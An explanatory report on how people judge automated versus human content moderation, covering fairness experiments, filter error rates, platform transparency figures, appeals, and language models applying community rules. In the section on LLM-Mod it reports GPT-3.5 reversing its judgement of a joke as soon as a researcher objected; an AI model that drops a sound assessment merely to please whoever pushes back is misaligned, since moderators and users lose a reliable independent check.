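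A filter does well on neutrality because it cannot favour friends. The roofer in the home-repair forum has no voice, though, unless a moderator answers messages. A prewritten notice can be polite, but the roofer may not feel respected when everyone receives the same text. A program has no motives, so the roofer can judge only the motives of whoever set it up.

Tyler also argues that people care about fair treatment because it shows them that they belong to a group and have standing in it. Outsiders can't give them that assurance, so when people deal with outsiders they pay more attention to whether they get the result they want. A volunteer moderator is a fellow member, while a company's classifier represents an organisation that many users feel no part of. On this account, fair procedure should matter more within a subreddit than across Facebook.

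### Do people who feel fairly treated break fewer rules?

Katsaros and colleagues tested the theory with Twitter's cooperation. They invited people who had broken its rules on hateful conduct, abuse or the promotion of self-harm in the past 30 days to take a survey. Twitter had made each of them acknowledge the violation and delete the tweet before using the site again. Of those who saw the invitation, 10,487 people, or 5.6%, started the survey. Over the next 90 days, 22% of them broke Twitter's rules again.

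Few of the users seemed malicious. About a third said they had thought the tweet was appropriate, and only 1.6% said they had wanted to harm someone. A quarter believed Twitter had no rules about behaviour or weren't sure whether it did, although Twitter had recently told them they had broken one.

People who rated the process as fairer were less likely to break the rules again, but the link was weak. The standardised coefficient is −0.05 in the paper's text and −0.07 in its diagram. If 22% of people reoffend, the standard deviation of reoffending is about 0.41, so someone whose fairness rating was one standard deviation above average was about 2 to 3 percentage points less likely to reoffend. Past violations predicted reoffending better, with a coefficient of 0.13, and the model explained only 3% of the variation.

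The link may not be causal either, because someone determined to keep posting abuse may be inclined to call any enforcement unfair. People who accept an invitation from a company that has just punished them are also probably unusual.

An earlier experiment on Facebook, by a team that included Tyler and Katsaros, gives better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers chose at random who received education about the rules in the week after Facebook removed one of their posts. People who received it were less likely to have posts removed later. But this education can teach people the rules as well as make enforcement seem fairer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fairness.

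On Twitter, feeling treated with respect had the strongest correlation with overall fairness (0.64), followed by understanding the reason for the decision (0.61). Having a chance to give one's point of view had the weakest (0.42). The importance of respect surprised the researchers, since nobody from Twitter had spoken to these users. They suggested that the lack of personal contact may have felt disrespectful. That could be a problem for automated moderation, but the researchers did not compare tweets caught by software with those caught by people.

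### The same decision from a different moderator

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, made a direct comparison with 93 American Facebook users. They used nine real posts that might count as incitement to violence, hate speech or misinformation. To find posts that divided opinion, they first asked 56 other people whether Facebook should remove each of 58 candidates.

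Each participant saw four decisions, supposedly made by a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a "digital jury" of Facebook users. The researchers chose at random whether each post had been taken down or left up, and didn't reveal until the end that the decisions were invented. After each one, participants rated five statements from 1 to 5:

- they were satisfied with how the moderator had handled the decision;
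- the moderator could be trusted;
- the moderator could be fair and impartial;
- Facebook should keep using this kind of moderator;
- this kind of moderator should have the authority to decide.

Expert panels scored 1.81 points higher than algorithms and 1.68 points higher than juries on perceived legitimacy, measured as a total from 5 to 25. Algorithms scored 0.78 points lower than contractors, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size.

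When participants compared the four directly, 51% chose the algorithm as the most impartial. Only 30% chose it as the most trustworthy, and 34% chose it as the least trustworthy. Its supporters said it had no agenda, while its critics said it couldn't understand context. In Tyler's terms, many people thought the algorithm was neutral but did not think neutrality was enough. Some trusted it only if people built it fairly and checked its work.

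Pan and colleagues had expected juries to do best, because they represent users and are fairly independent of the company, but 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views. This counts against the idea that people naturally prefer enforcement by their peers. However, a jury of random Facebook users is very different from the regulars of a subreddit, who know its rules and will meet one another again.

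Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Common sense or censorship*, ran a much larger experiment in April 2020, with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Each participant read a post that contained either profanity or hate speech against immigrants or foreigners, then saw a notice that a moderator had removed it. The moderator was either an employee with a common local name (John in the American version) or an algorithm called ModerHate. The notice either gave no further reason, linked to the community guidelines, or named the specific violation.

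Participants' ratings of John, an employee, and ModerHate, an algorithm, did not differ significantly in fairness, legitimacy or trust on seven-point scales. When the moderator removed a profane post without giving a reason, the estimated difference in legitimacy was 0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.10. The true difference is probably no more than about 0.2 points in either direction, so this is stronger evidence than Pan and colleagues' inconclusive comparison of algorithms and contractors. Giving a specific reason raised trust in John slightly more than in ModerHate.

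When the notice gave no reason, participants rated the algorithm as more transparent than the employee (4.90 compared with 4.66). The two scored about the same when the notice named the violation. Perhaps people assume that a program follows fixed rules, so its decisions need less explanation.

Participants in all three countries thought removing hate speech was fairer than removing profanity. In the United States the gap was 1.24 points, many times larger than any difference between the moderators. Both moderators had identified the violation correctly, but Gonçalves and colleagues cite research in which people penalised algorithms more than humans for mistakes. Participants might therefore have favoured the employee if the experiment had included wrongful removals.

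*When AI moderates online content* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) reports an experiment in which 676 people judged how a moderator had classified posts that might contain hate speech or suicidal thoughts. The moderator was an AI, a human or both together, and had either flagged the post or not. On average, participants trusted the AI as much as the human, but their trust depended on which assumptions about machines came to mind. Letting participants give feedback to the algorithm raised their trust because it gave them a greater sense of agency. People who give feedback have much less power than moderators who can rewrite an AutoModerator rule, but even limited influence may make an automated system easier to accept.

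Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. In a companion study by the same researchers, users with conservative views were more likely to trust AI moderation, according to Penn State. Molina suggested emphasising human involvement to people with negative stereotypes of AI and the machine's accuracy to people with positive ones. That might make decisions easier to accept without making them better. In another Penn State article, Molina said future research should help people understand AI as well as trust it.

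The experiment described by Newswise had a more realistic setting. Marie Ozanne and colleagues told nearly 400 people that they were testing a new site for sharing pictures of food. The users around them were bots, and the "human" moderators were presented as fellow users. People doubted the AI moderator more than the other moderators only when a harassing comment was ambiguous.

| Study | Participants | Human comparison | How the machine compared |
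|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 93 Facebook users in the US | Contractors, experts and juries of users | Less legitimate than experts; no clear difference from contractors or juries |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 2,870 people in three countries | A platform employee | No difference in fairness, legitimacy or trust; more transparent when neither gave a reason |
| Molina and Sundar | 676 people | A human, alone or with AI | Equally trusted on average |
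| Ozanne and colleagues | Nearly 400 people | Other users | Less trusted on an ambiguous comment; about equal on a clear one |

The experiments suggest that people accept a machine's decision on clear violations but may doubt it when a post needs interpretation. Pan and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since their posts were all disputed and the algorithm scored slightly lower than the contractor. But the type of human moderator varied between experiments, so the results may reflect people's opinions of contractors or employees as much as their opinions of machines. In Pan and colleagues' study, 42% of participants expressed the view that groups judge better than individuals, which counts against a lone contractor.

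Attitudes may also have changed. Gonçalves and colleagues collected their answers in 2020, and the studies by Pan and Molina appeared by July 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Participants probably imagined a cruder program than the language models that Reddit now uses. People who have since talked to a chatbot may be readier to believe that software can understand an ambiguous comment, but they may also have seen chatbots make confident mistakes.

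Evidence from users' behaviour on Reddit up to 2025 is more favourable to machines. Zhou and colleagues found that users complied more after removals by bots, and were most likely to post less after a removal by a shared team account. They suggest that a bot's decision feels less personal. It is unclear whether a team account is a person or a program, so users may feel that they have nobody to appeal to.

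The gap between bots and people was widest for harmful or illegal posts, where one might expect users to want a human. The study did not measure how users felt, so its explanation is a plausible guess. An experiment could test it by sending the same message from bot and human accounts.

### Agreement outweighs the choice of moderator

Pan and colleagues also asked participants whether Facebook ought to remove each post, and used the answers to score how well the decision matched the participant's own view. In simplified form, their model is

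legitimacy = constant + 1.87 × agreement + moderator effect + other effects,

where agreement has five levels. Moving up one level adds 1.87 points, about as much as replacing the algorithm with an expert panel. Moving from complete disagreement to complete agreement adds about 7.4 points.

When a participant strongly believes a post should stay up, a moderator that removes it scores about 7.4 points lower than one that leaves it up. An expert panel scores only 1.8 points higher than an algorithm that makes the same decision. An algorithm that leaves the post up would therefore score about 5.6 points higher than an expert panel that removes it.

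Participants' agreement with a decision also mattered about equally for every kind of moderator. Pan and colleagues found that participants gave experts a slightly higher score whatever the decision, but found no sign that they forgave experts more readily than algorithms for a decision they disliked. This matters because a legitimate authority is most useful when it has to make unpopular decisions.

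The design probably exaggerates the role of agreement, because the researchers chose posts that divided people and one of the five statements was directly about satisfaction with the decision. Separate analyses of each statement gave consistent results, though, so that statement alone can't explain the pattern. Gonçalves and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern. The more participants agreed with the removed post, the less legitimate they considered its removal, by about 0.08 points for each point of agreement. Over the whole seven-point scale, that comes to about half a point, which is still far more than the difference between John and ModerHate.

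Katsaros and colleagues seem to have found the opposite on Twitter. People's ratings of the details of their treatment were more strongly linked to overall fairness (0.52) than their agreement with the decision was (0.35). But the two studies measured different things: Pan and colleagues changed who made the decision and described each moderator only briefly, while Katsaros and colleagues asked people how Twitter had treated them, including whether it had explained itself and considered their point of view.

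The Twitter result may overstate the importance of treatment, because each person answered all the questions at once. Someone angry about losing a tweet might rate Twitter poorly on everything. Even so, the two studies are consistent if people care more about how a moderator treats them than about whether the moderator is a person or a machine. A bot that gives a reason and passes complaints to a person might then seem fairer than a human moderator who deletes posts without explanation.

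If agreement with decisions matters most, who controls the rules may matter more than whether people or software apply them. Members will probably agree with more decisions from a filter that applies their subreddit's own ban on advertising than from a company's sitewide classifier. They might therefore accept their own bot more readily than the company's human staff. None of the four experiments tested this, because none used a moderator that participants' own community had chosen or set up.

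### How members talk about their own moderators

Pan and colleagues left out community moderation, arguing that researchers should study it in the context of each community's norms. Weld, Leibmann and colleagues did so in *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024), collecting 1.89 million posts and comments that Reddit users in 8,477 subreddits wrote about their own moderators between January 2020 and June 2021.

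The researchers searched for the words "mod" and "moderator", used one language model to discard comments about unrelated things such as video game mods, and trained another to judge the writer's attitude to the moderators. The second model agreed with the researchers' own labels 72% of the time, compared with 89% for individual human labellers. Its label for any single comment is therefore unreliable, but averages over thousands of comments are more informative.

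About 40% of the comments were negative and 9% were positive. People seldom comment to say that moderation is going well, so these figures don't show that most members dislike their moderators. Moderators could also have deleted criticism, but in a sample of 100 subreddits, only about 1% of removed posts and comments mentioned moderators.

Stricter enforcement was associated with less negative attitudes towards moderators in news subreddits and more negative attitudes elsewhere. In news subreddits, 48% of the talk about moderators was negative where they removed no more than 1% of posts and comments, compared with 39% where they removed between 2% and 3%. In other subreddits, the share was 26% where moderators removed less and 33% where they removed more. News readers may appreciate the removal of unreliable stories more than hobby forum members appreciate the removal of off-topic jokes.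 But enforcement may not be the cause, because a quarrelsome community would produce both more removals and more complaints.

These figures combine removals by people and bots, so they can't show whether members blame moderators less for a bot's removals. They suggest that members' reaction to automation depends on what it removes, as it did in the experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues.

Members also spoke better of moderators with less to do. Communities with fewer than five posts and comments a day per moderator used positive language about their moderators 2.5 times as often as communities with more than 100. A bot could reduce moderators' workload in a busy community. But if members mainly value seeing their moderators around, the bot would help only when moderators spend the time saved where members can see them.

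Changes in attitudes after new moderators joined support the idea that members value a moderator's presence in the community. Weld and colleagues compared attitudes in the four weeks before and after each appointment. The positive share of talk about moderators rose by 2.5 percentage points when the new moderator had been active in the community and elsewhere on Reddit, and stayed active in the community afterwards. It fell by 0.5 points when none of these was true. Activity in the community after the appointment mattered most.

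Under Tyler's theory, this would be because members recognise an active moderator as one of them, and so take fair treatment from that person as a sign of their standing in the group. Another possibility is that active moderators know the community better and make fewer bad decisions. A bot might match their knowledge and decisions without being seen as a member. He's study of AutoModerator also found that moderators' casual talk fell in small subreddits with few rules, so a bot may deprive some communities of the contact that makes members like their moderators.

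Letting members help choose moderators had mixed results. Some subreddits recruited moderators publicly, through open applications, nominations or elections. After these appointments, positive talk rose by 2.7 points and negative talk by 3.0. In the laboratory, people cooperated more readily under rules they had voted for, but on Reddit a public appointment may also revive old quarrels or disappoint people who backed someone else.

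### Accepting a decision and upholding a rule

James Gibson, a political scientist who studies courts, distinguishes approval of a particular decision from "diffuse support", general goodwill that helps people tolerate decisions they dislike. The US Supreme Court drew on this goodwill when it settled the disputed 2000 presidential election in *Bush v. Gore*. Officials complied quickly, and the court's standing did not measurably suffer.

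Pan and colleagues adapted several of their survey statements from Gibson's research on courts. Goodwill towards a court, though, builds up over many years, and their participants saw each kind of moderator make one decision in a survey that took about 15 minutes. A member who has watched a subreddit's filter remove hundreds of obvious advertisements may forgive it a mistake, while one who has seen it delete good posts may object even when it is right. Unlike a one-off experiment, surveying the same members several times in the months after a bot arrives could capture these effects of experience.

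The questions in these experiments also concern the moderator and the decision, not the rule. A participant may agree that ModerHate had the right to delete a post without feeling bound by the rule or believing that other members care about it. Bicchieri considers such beliefs about other members part of what makes a rule a social norm. In *A systematic review of the effects of AI-assisted moderation*, Yu, Otto and colleagues (2024) found that research concentrates on the removal of harmful content and called for more work on how AI might help foster norms.

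Members who accept automated decisions could also do less to enforce the rules themselves. A member who trusts a filter completely and leaves it to remove every advertisement would do nothing to uphold the rule against advertising, but would appear in a survey to see enforcement as highly legitimate.

In a survey of 500 users of Weibo, a Chinese social media site, Zhu and Song found that people who thought the site's reporting system was fair and transparent engaged more in moderation. This fits Tyler's view that fair procedures lead people to take responsibility for rules. The link may also arise because people who report often come to think well of a system that has acted on their reports. Weibo's system depends on users to report harmful posts, so the survey can't show whether trust in a filter that works without them has the same effect.

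## How often is automated enforcement wrong, and can members correct it?

Automated filters may wrongly remove only a small share of acceptable posts, but those mistakes can make up a large share of all removals. Members can sometimes get a post restored, but changing the rule or model that removed it is harder. Outsiders have few ways to check how often the largest platforms' software is wrong.

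### Why a good filter makes so many mistakes

Suppose the home-repair forum receives 100,000 comments and 5% of them break a rule. A filter catches 90% of the 5,000 violations and wrongly flags 2% of the 95,000 acceptable comments. It would remove 4,500 violations and 1,900 acceptable comments, so about 30% of its removals would be errors.

The filter removes 2% of acceptable comments (its false positive rate) and catches 90% of violations (its recall). Only 70% of its removals are correct (its precision). A seller could truthfully say that the filter leaves 98% of acceptable comments alone, even though 30% of the comments it removes break no rule.

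If *v* is the share of comments that break a rule, *d* the share of violations the filter catches, and *f* its false positive rate, the share of removals that are errors is

*f*(1 − *v*) / [*f*(1 − *v*) + *dv*].

The table applies this to the same filter in forums where violations are more or less common.

| Comments that break a rule | Violations removed | Acceptable comments removed | Share of removals that are errors |
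|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 17% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 1,900 | 30% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 96% |

As violations become rarer, the filter catches fewer of them but still removes about as many acceptable comments. If members learned the rule and stopped breaking it, most of the filter's removals would eventually be mistakes. Moderators could then change AutoModerator's action from "remove" to "filter", so a person checks each case.

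### Mistakes about particular groups

Automated filters make more mistakes about some kinds of speech than others. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five moderation services that other websites can use, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. In 2024 they sent the services more than five million queries, using texts that people had labelled, half as hateful and half as acceptable.

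On a collection of fairly long comments, Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7.5% of the acceptable ones and missed 8.1% of the hateful ones, while Google's wrongly flagged 58.4% and missed 1.8%. On a collection of mostly implied hate speech, which uses no slurs, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of acceptable texts and missed 75.4% of hateful ones.

Even at Amazon's rates, about 61% of removals would be errors in a forum where 5% of comments were hateful. Ordinary comments may be easier to judge than those in the test, which would lower that figure. Websites can also choose their own thresholds, and Hartmann and colleagues found signs that poorly chosen thresholds had caused some of the mistakes.

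The services often treated words for a group, such as "black", as evidence of hate. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people as hateful, although only 200 were. The services also tended to flag reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, and counter-speech, which challenges hate. Counter-speech is often a peer sanction, so a filter that removes it penalises members for enforcing the norm and hides their disapproval from onlookers.

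Older classifiers could also be arbitrary. For *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained models to detect toxic text, changing only the random seed, a number that sets a model's starting point. The models were about equally accurate overall, but the decision on roughly 30% of texts could change with the seed. They disagreed even about some texts on which every human annotator had agreed. A member whose post was removed couldn't discover that the decision depended on the seed, because the seed was chosen before the model saw the post.

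### Language-model moderators in 2026

Newer systems check each post against a platform's written policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested several of these systems on posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Two of the researchers labelled each post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements. Of 1,000 randomly chosen posts, 2.7% broke the policy.

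The table shows how the models did with the full policy on the random posts and on 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had already flagged. That service combines software and human moderators.

| | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | Precision, already flagged posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 88% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 87% |
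| Bluesky's own service | 100% | 12% | 83% |

The models' precision was much lower on random posts than on already flagged posts, mainly because few random posts broke the policy, while about 84% of the already flagged ones did. Based on the figures, the models wrongly flagged only about 1% to 4% of acceptable random posts, close to the 2% in the invented forum. Even so, 45% to 69% of the random posts they flagged were acceptable.

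The language models found about five times as many violations as Bluesky's service but made many more mistakes. They flagged none of 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as universities and news outlets. Llama Guard, a model built specifically to detect unsafe text and images, flagged 15% of them when it used its own list of harms.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the random posts included only about 27 violations. The researchers also judged each post without the surrounding conversation, which matters most when judging rudeness, and they did not use experienced moderators' judgments as their standard.

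Language models do worse where moderators disagree. *The Gray Area* gave six models a subreddit's description and rules and asked whether to approve or remove a comment. Guessing would score about 0.5. The best model scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had settled without dispute and 0.51 on cases they had disputed among themselves. The best model scored 0.59 on cases where a human had disagreed with a bot, so a language model might catch some of a keyword filter's mistakes.

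Reclaimed slurs remain especially difficult for automated moderation. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five people from the community concerned. Agreement with the community's majority view ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The models agreed least with the community about the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

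These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and WildGuard was designed to check conversations with chatbots. The annotators also assumed that each author belonged to the group, which a real moderator may not know. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved results for some systems and worsened them for others. One system that improved had simply become less likely to flag either use.

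### What the companies report

Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, which means about one removal in ten was a mistake. It also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Users produced hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so even a rate below 0.1% could mean more than 100 million mistaken removals.

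Over the next few years, Meta plans to rely more on language models and less on human review. It reported that in one test, the models detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than its existing software and reviewers did.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports to use a common format, which cover July to December 2025. The table shows the companies' own figures for five platforms.

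| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube (excluding advertisements) | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

Accuracy here is the share of all decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave a post alone. It is not very informative when violations are rare. In the invented forum, a filter that removed nothing would be 95% accurate. Facebook could therefore have missed nearly half of the violations even though its accuracy rounds to 100%.

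Facebook's precision is higher in the EU report than in Meta's global one, but the EU figure covers only automated moderation. YouTube's recall is so low that it may reflect how the company calculated the figure more than how its software performs.

Outsiders can't easily check these numbers, because each company decides what counts as a correct removal. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work at Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that EU rules leave "accuracy" undefined. A platform could calculate it as the share of decisions that it didn't reverse after a complaint, and then improve its score by reversing fewer.

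The EU also requires platforms to record each moderation decision in a public database, with a statement of reasons. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied submitted 630 million entries in six months. The entries don't include the posts, so researchers can't tell whether a removal was right.

Members can't always tell whether software made a decision. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no entry in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual, although it made many of them almost instantly. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already described similar mismatches, and they continued after the common format was introduced. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative under its terms, while the database held about 170,000.

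### How people compare

Human moderators miss most violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) examined comments in 97 of the most popular subreddits for breaches of eight norms that most large subreddits share, such as those against personal attacks and bigotry. A classifier picked out almost every comment that might be a violation, and people checked a sample of these to estimate the total.

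Moderators removed 4.86% of violating comments in 2016–17 and 10.54% in late 2020. Many moderation teams also used AutoModerator, so these figures are a baseline for teams, not for people working unaided. Moderators also left some of these comments up deliberately, because certain subreddits allow vulgar language that others forbid.

A recall of 10% is close to the 12% for Bluesky's service and far below the 58% to 67% for the language models. The comparison is rough because the sites, rules and years differ. It still suggests that switching to a language model could greatly change what members see, by removing violations that moderators have always missed or tolerated.

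Guo and Caine collected 36,514 recent actions from 340 subreddits that published their moderation logs in 2019. Bots took 24% of the actions but made 46% of the removals, 6,792 compared with 8,086 by people. About 76% of bots' actions were removals, while people mostly did other things, such as approving posts. Bots made a larger share of removals in busy subreddits, and people made a larger share in subreddits on sensitive subjects. Each subreddit contributed at most 500 actions, so small communities have more weight in the sample than in Reddit's totals.

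Guo and Caine also checked 96 of the removed posts and comments by hand, some removed by bots and others by people, and found that all had broken a rule. A sample this small could easily miss an error rate of 1% or 2%, but an error rate of 30% would almost certainly have shown up.

*The Gray Area* reports less favourable results for bots. In its logs, which run to November 2022, 87% of disputes began with a bot's decision and ended with a human's. In 93% of those, a moderator approved something the bot had removed. The paper also reports that bots took part in only 46% of disputed cases, which is hard to reconcile with the 87%.

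Some of the bots' mistakes were crude. A filter meant to enforce a ban on discussing transgender topics removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched the letters "tren". But a moderator's approval of a removed post doesn't always mean that the bot was wrong, because moderators may have set it to "filter" posts for them to check, and they sometimes remove and restore whole threads at once.

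### From notice to reversal

Members can contest a removal only if they know about it, and a subreddit's bot may not notify them. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give members the reasons for a removal and tell them how to seek redress. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) found that the EU database has a place for the facts behind a decision and for whether software made it, but none for the ways to seek redress. The notices sent to members may still include them.

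Vague reasons make it harder for members to contest decisions. Platforms often file decisions under catch-all categories, and *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) suggests this is partly because the database's categories fit platforms' own rules poorly.

Many people with a good case never appeal. Suppose that in the invented forum, one in ten of the 1,900 wrongly removed comments leads to an appeal, and moderators grant every appeal. The forum would reverse 190 of its 6,400 removals, or 3%, although 30% were wrong.

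Agarwal and colleagues therefore treat successful appeals as a minimum count of errors and not as an estimate. If a platform makes *D* removals and reverses *R* of them, and a share *e* of those reversals don't reflect real errors, the error rate is at least

(1 − *e*)*R* / *D*.

In one illustration, a platform reverses 47,000 of a million removals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, no matter who appealed. If the platform had promised an error rate of 3% or less, it would have broken that promise unless more than 36% of the reversals did not correct mistakes. A low number of reversals doesn't show that the error rate is low, because people may not have appealed or the platform may have refused their appeals.

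Appeals also protect people unevenly, because groups that appeal less get fewer mistakes corrected. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites research finding that platforms moderate political conservatives, transgender users and African-American users more often than other users. These groups therefore have more decisions to contest, some of which are probably mistaken.

Whether an appeal corrects a mistake also depends on who reviews it. On a large platform, reviewers usually work from the same policy, training and tools as the system they are checking. If the reviewers and the system misread a rule in the same way, the appeal will fail and the company's audit will count the removal as correct. A subreddit's moderators know its norms better, but the moderator who answers the complaint may have written the keyword rule that removed the post. On Wikipedia, another editor can restore an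 edit that a bot has undone.

A successful appeal usually reverses only that one decision. If a moderator restores a comment removed for containing "entrenched," the bot will still remove the next one like it until somebody edits the pattern. But AutoModerator's rules are easy to edit, so ten complaints about the same word could lead to a better rule the same day.

A company's classifier is harder to correct, because its criteria come from training. Chance and Chang found that changing the written instructions had no effect on WildGuard or LlamaGuard 3, whose criteria were also the hardest to see. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to a later version of Llama Guard, it made fewer mistakes but still did worse than the general-purpose model it was based on. Members who win an appeal against such a system depend on the company to retrain it or change its thresholds.

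### When one removal casts doubt on a rule

Mistaken removals could damage members' view of a rule as well as their trust in the filter. Suppose a member of the home-repair forum writes "get a free quote before you hire anyone", and the bot removes it as advertising. The member may first conclude that the bot made a mistake. If nobody answers the complaint, the member may decide that the moderators don't care. After several such removals, the member may come to think that the rule forbids useful advice, or that other members can't really support it. The member would then have lost what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation, the belief that others think the rule should be followed.

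Active members are the most likely to have an acceptable comment removed by mistake. With a 2% false positive rate, someone who writes 50 acceptable comments can expect to lose one, and has about a 64% chance of losing at least one if mistakes happen at random. That person doesn't see the filter's thousands of correct removals. Members of a group whose comments filters often misclassify would lose more, and could reasonably suspect that the rule itself is aimed at them.

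The evidence is strongest for the start of this process. Jhaver and colleagues surveyed Reddit users whose posts had been removed, and few accepted the removal, although many of the others may have broken a rule.

*The Gray Area* found that complaints about moderation were a common theme among disputed comments. Commenters often criticised enforcement in general as opaque, inconsistent or too harsh, not just a particular removal. But the subreddits were mostly political or controversial, and the study didn't test whether a mistaken removal had prompted the complaints.

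Mistakes may also lead people to withdraw. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which wrongful removals of posts about disability led the people who posted them to censor themselves or participate less. People who withdraw may still believe in the rule, but they no longer help uphold it.

None of these studies measured whether people's support for a rule fell after a mistaken removal or recovered after a successful appeal. Practitioners interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* thought that a good process could protect legitimacy. One said that people acting in good faith may follow decisions they dislike if the process and results are defensible. This fits Tyler's theory, but it is only a professional opinion.

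Correcting a mistake could strengthen a norm. *The Gray Area* argues that disagreements between moderators can set precedents and reshape a community's norms. Ordinary members can learn from a precedent only if they hear about it, but most subreddits don't publish their moderation logs. A restored comment reappears in the thread with no sign that anyone disputed its removal.

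## Who decides what a rule means when a language model applies it?

Moderators work out what a rule means when they argue over disputed comments. A language model can apply a vague rule without that argument, which leaves some of the interpretation to whoever writes the model's instructions and some to the company that runs the model. Reddit began opening such a system to new communities in August 2026, and some moderators doubt that it can replace their existing tools.

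### One vague rule, step by step

Suppose a newcomer to the home-repair forum asks whether to switch off the power before replacing a light switch, and gets a dozen jokes about funerals. After a long discussion, members agree on a new rule, "Be kind to beginners." They also reach some unwritten understandings. For example, nobody minds a blunt warning about danger, and most think regulars can still tease one another.

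The moderators then give the rule to a language model as an instruction and have it judge comments against it. Researchers call this method policy-as-prompt. It has four steps:

1. A moderator turns the rule into a prompt, the text that instructs the model.
2. Software sends the model this prompt along with each new comment.
3. The model returns a judgement, often with a reason.
4. If the model finds a violation, the software does whatever the moderators have chosen, such as removing the comment.

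The moderator might write this prompt:

```
Rule: Be kind to beginners.
Flag comments that mock or belittle someone for asking a basic question.
Do not flag blunt warnings about safety.
Answer "violation" or "no violation" and give a one-sentence reason.
```

One member replies to the newcomer, "Stop. Don't touch that panel until you've shut off the main breaker." Another writes, "Everyone starts somewhere, and you've clearly just started." A keyword filter would pass both because neither contains a rude word. The model should pass the first because the prompt mentions safety warnings. Whether the second is unkind depends on its tone and its author. A moderator who knows the author as a friendly regular might leave it up, but the model lacks that information unless the software sends it the author's history.

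| Question about the rule | Who answers when moderators apply it | Who answers when a model applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a blunt safety warning unkind? | Moderators who followed the discussion | Whoever wrote the prompt, or the model if the prompt doesn't cover it |
| Is this comment a joke or an insult? | A moderator who may know both members | The model, from the text it receives |
| Should a doubtful comment stay up? | A moderator, case by case | The model, together with the action the moderators chose in advance |
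| What if members' idea of kindness changes? | Moderators, as they notice the change | Moderators if they rewrite the prompt, or the company if it updates the model |

The moderators' prompt is also only one of several sets of instructions given to the model. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the model developer's instructions take priority over those of a business that builds on the model, and the business's over those of its users. A rule that seems firm in the moderators' prompt may therefore be overridden by instructions written with different aims. If the developer had told the model to treat graphic talk of death as harmful, for example, the model might flag a warning that a live wire can kill, regardless of the forum's prompt.

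### What the prompt leaves out

In an early test, *LLM-Mod* (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the full rules of several subreddits and asked it to judge 600 acceptable posts and 144 that broke a rule. The model passed 92.3% of the acceptable posts but caught only 43.1% of the violations. Asking it to summarise the rules, define their key terms or invent its own examples of violations before judging a post did not consistently help.

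The model did best when particular wording signalled a violation. r/AskHistorians forbids hypothetical questions, and the model recognised them when the post had a "what if" structure, such as one asking what Alexander the Great would have conquered next if he had lived longer. ChangeMyView requires people to hold the opinions they post, but the model missed a post in which someone described a friend's view of running and then disagreed with it.

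GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to current systems. But a better model would still fail in one of the same ways. The subreddit r/OutOfTheLoop may remove questions that are already on its front page, and the researchers hadn't given the model the front page. The prompt also lacks much of what moderators know when they apply "Be kind to beginners", such as which members have been picking on others this week.

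The model was also easy to overrule. It flagged a pun on r/Jokes as discriminatory, then changed its judgement when a researcher, playing the moderator, told it that the joke didn't discriminate. This leaves the final decision to a person, but a model that reverses its judgement so easily isn't much of a check on a moderator who has misread the rule.

Newer models have trouble with cases that divide people. In *The Gray Area*, the best model did little better than guessing on comments that moderators had disputed among themselves. A rule as vague as "Be kind to beginners" will lead to many such disputes. Members haven't agreed on what the rule means in those cases, so the model applies a meaning of its own.

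### Reddit's Rules Hub

In Reddit's Rules Hub, moderators write a rule in plain language, and a language model judges whether a post or comment breaks the rule's intent. Reddit opened the tool to all newly created subreddits on 5 August 2026. Horne reported that moderators from more than 700 communities, including members of Reddit's moderator council, had tested it over the previous few months.

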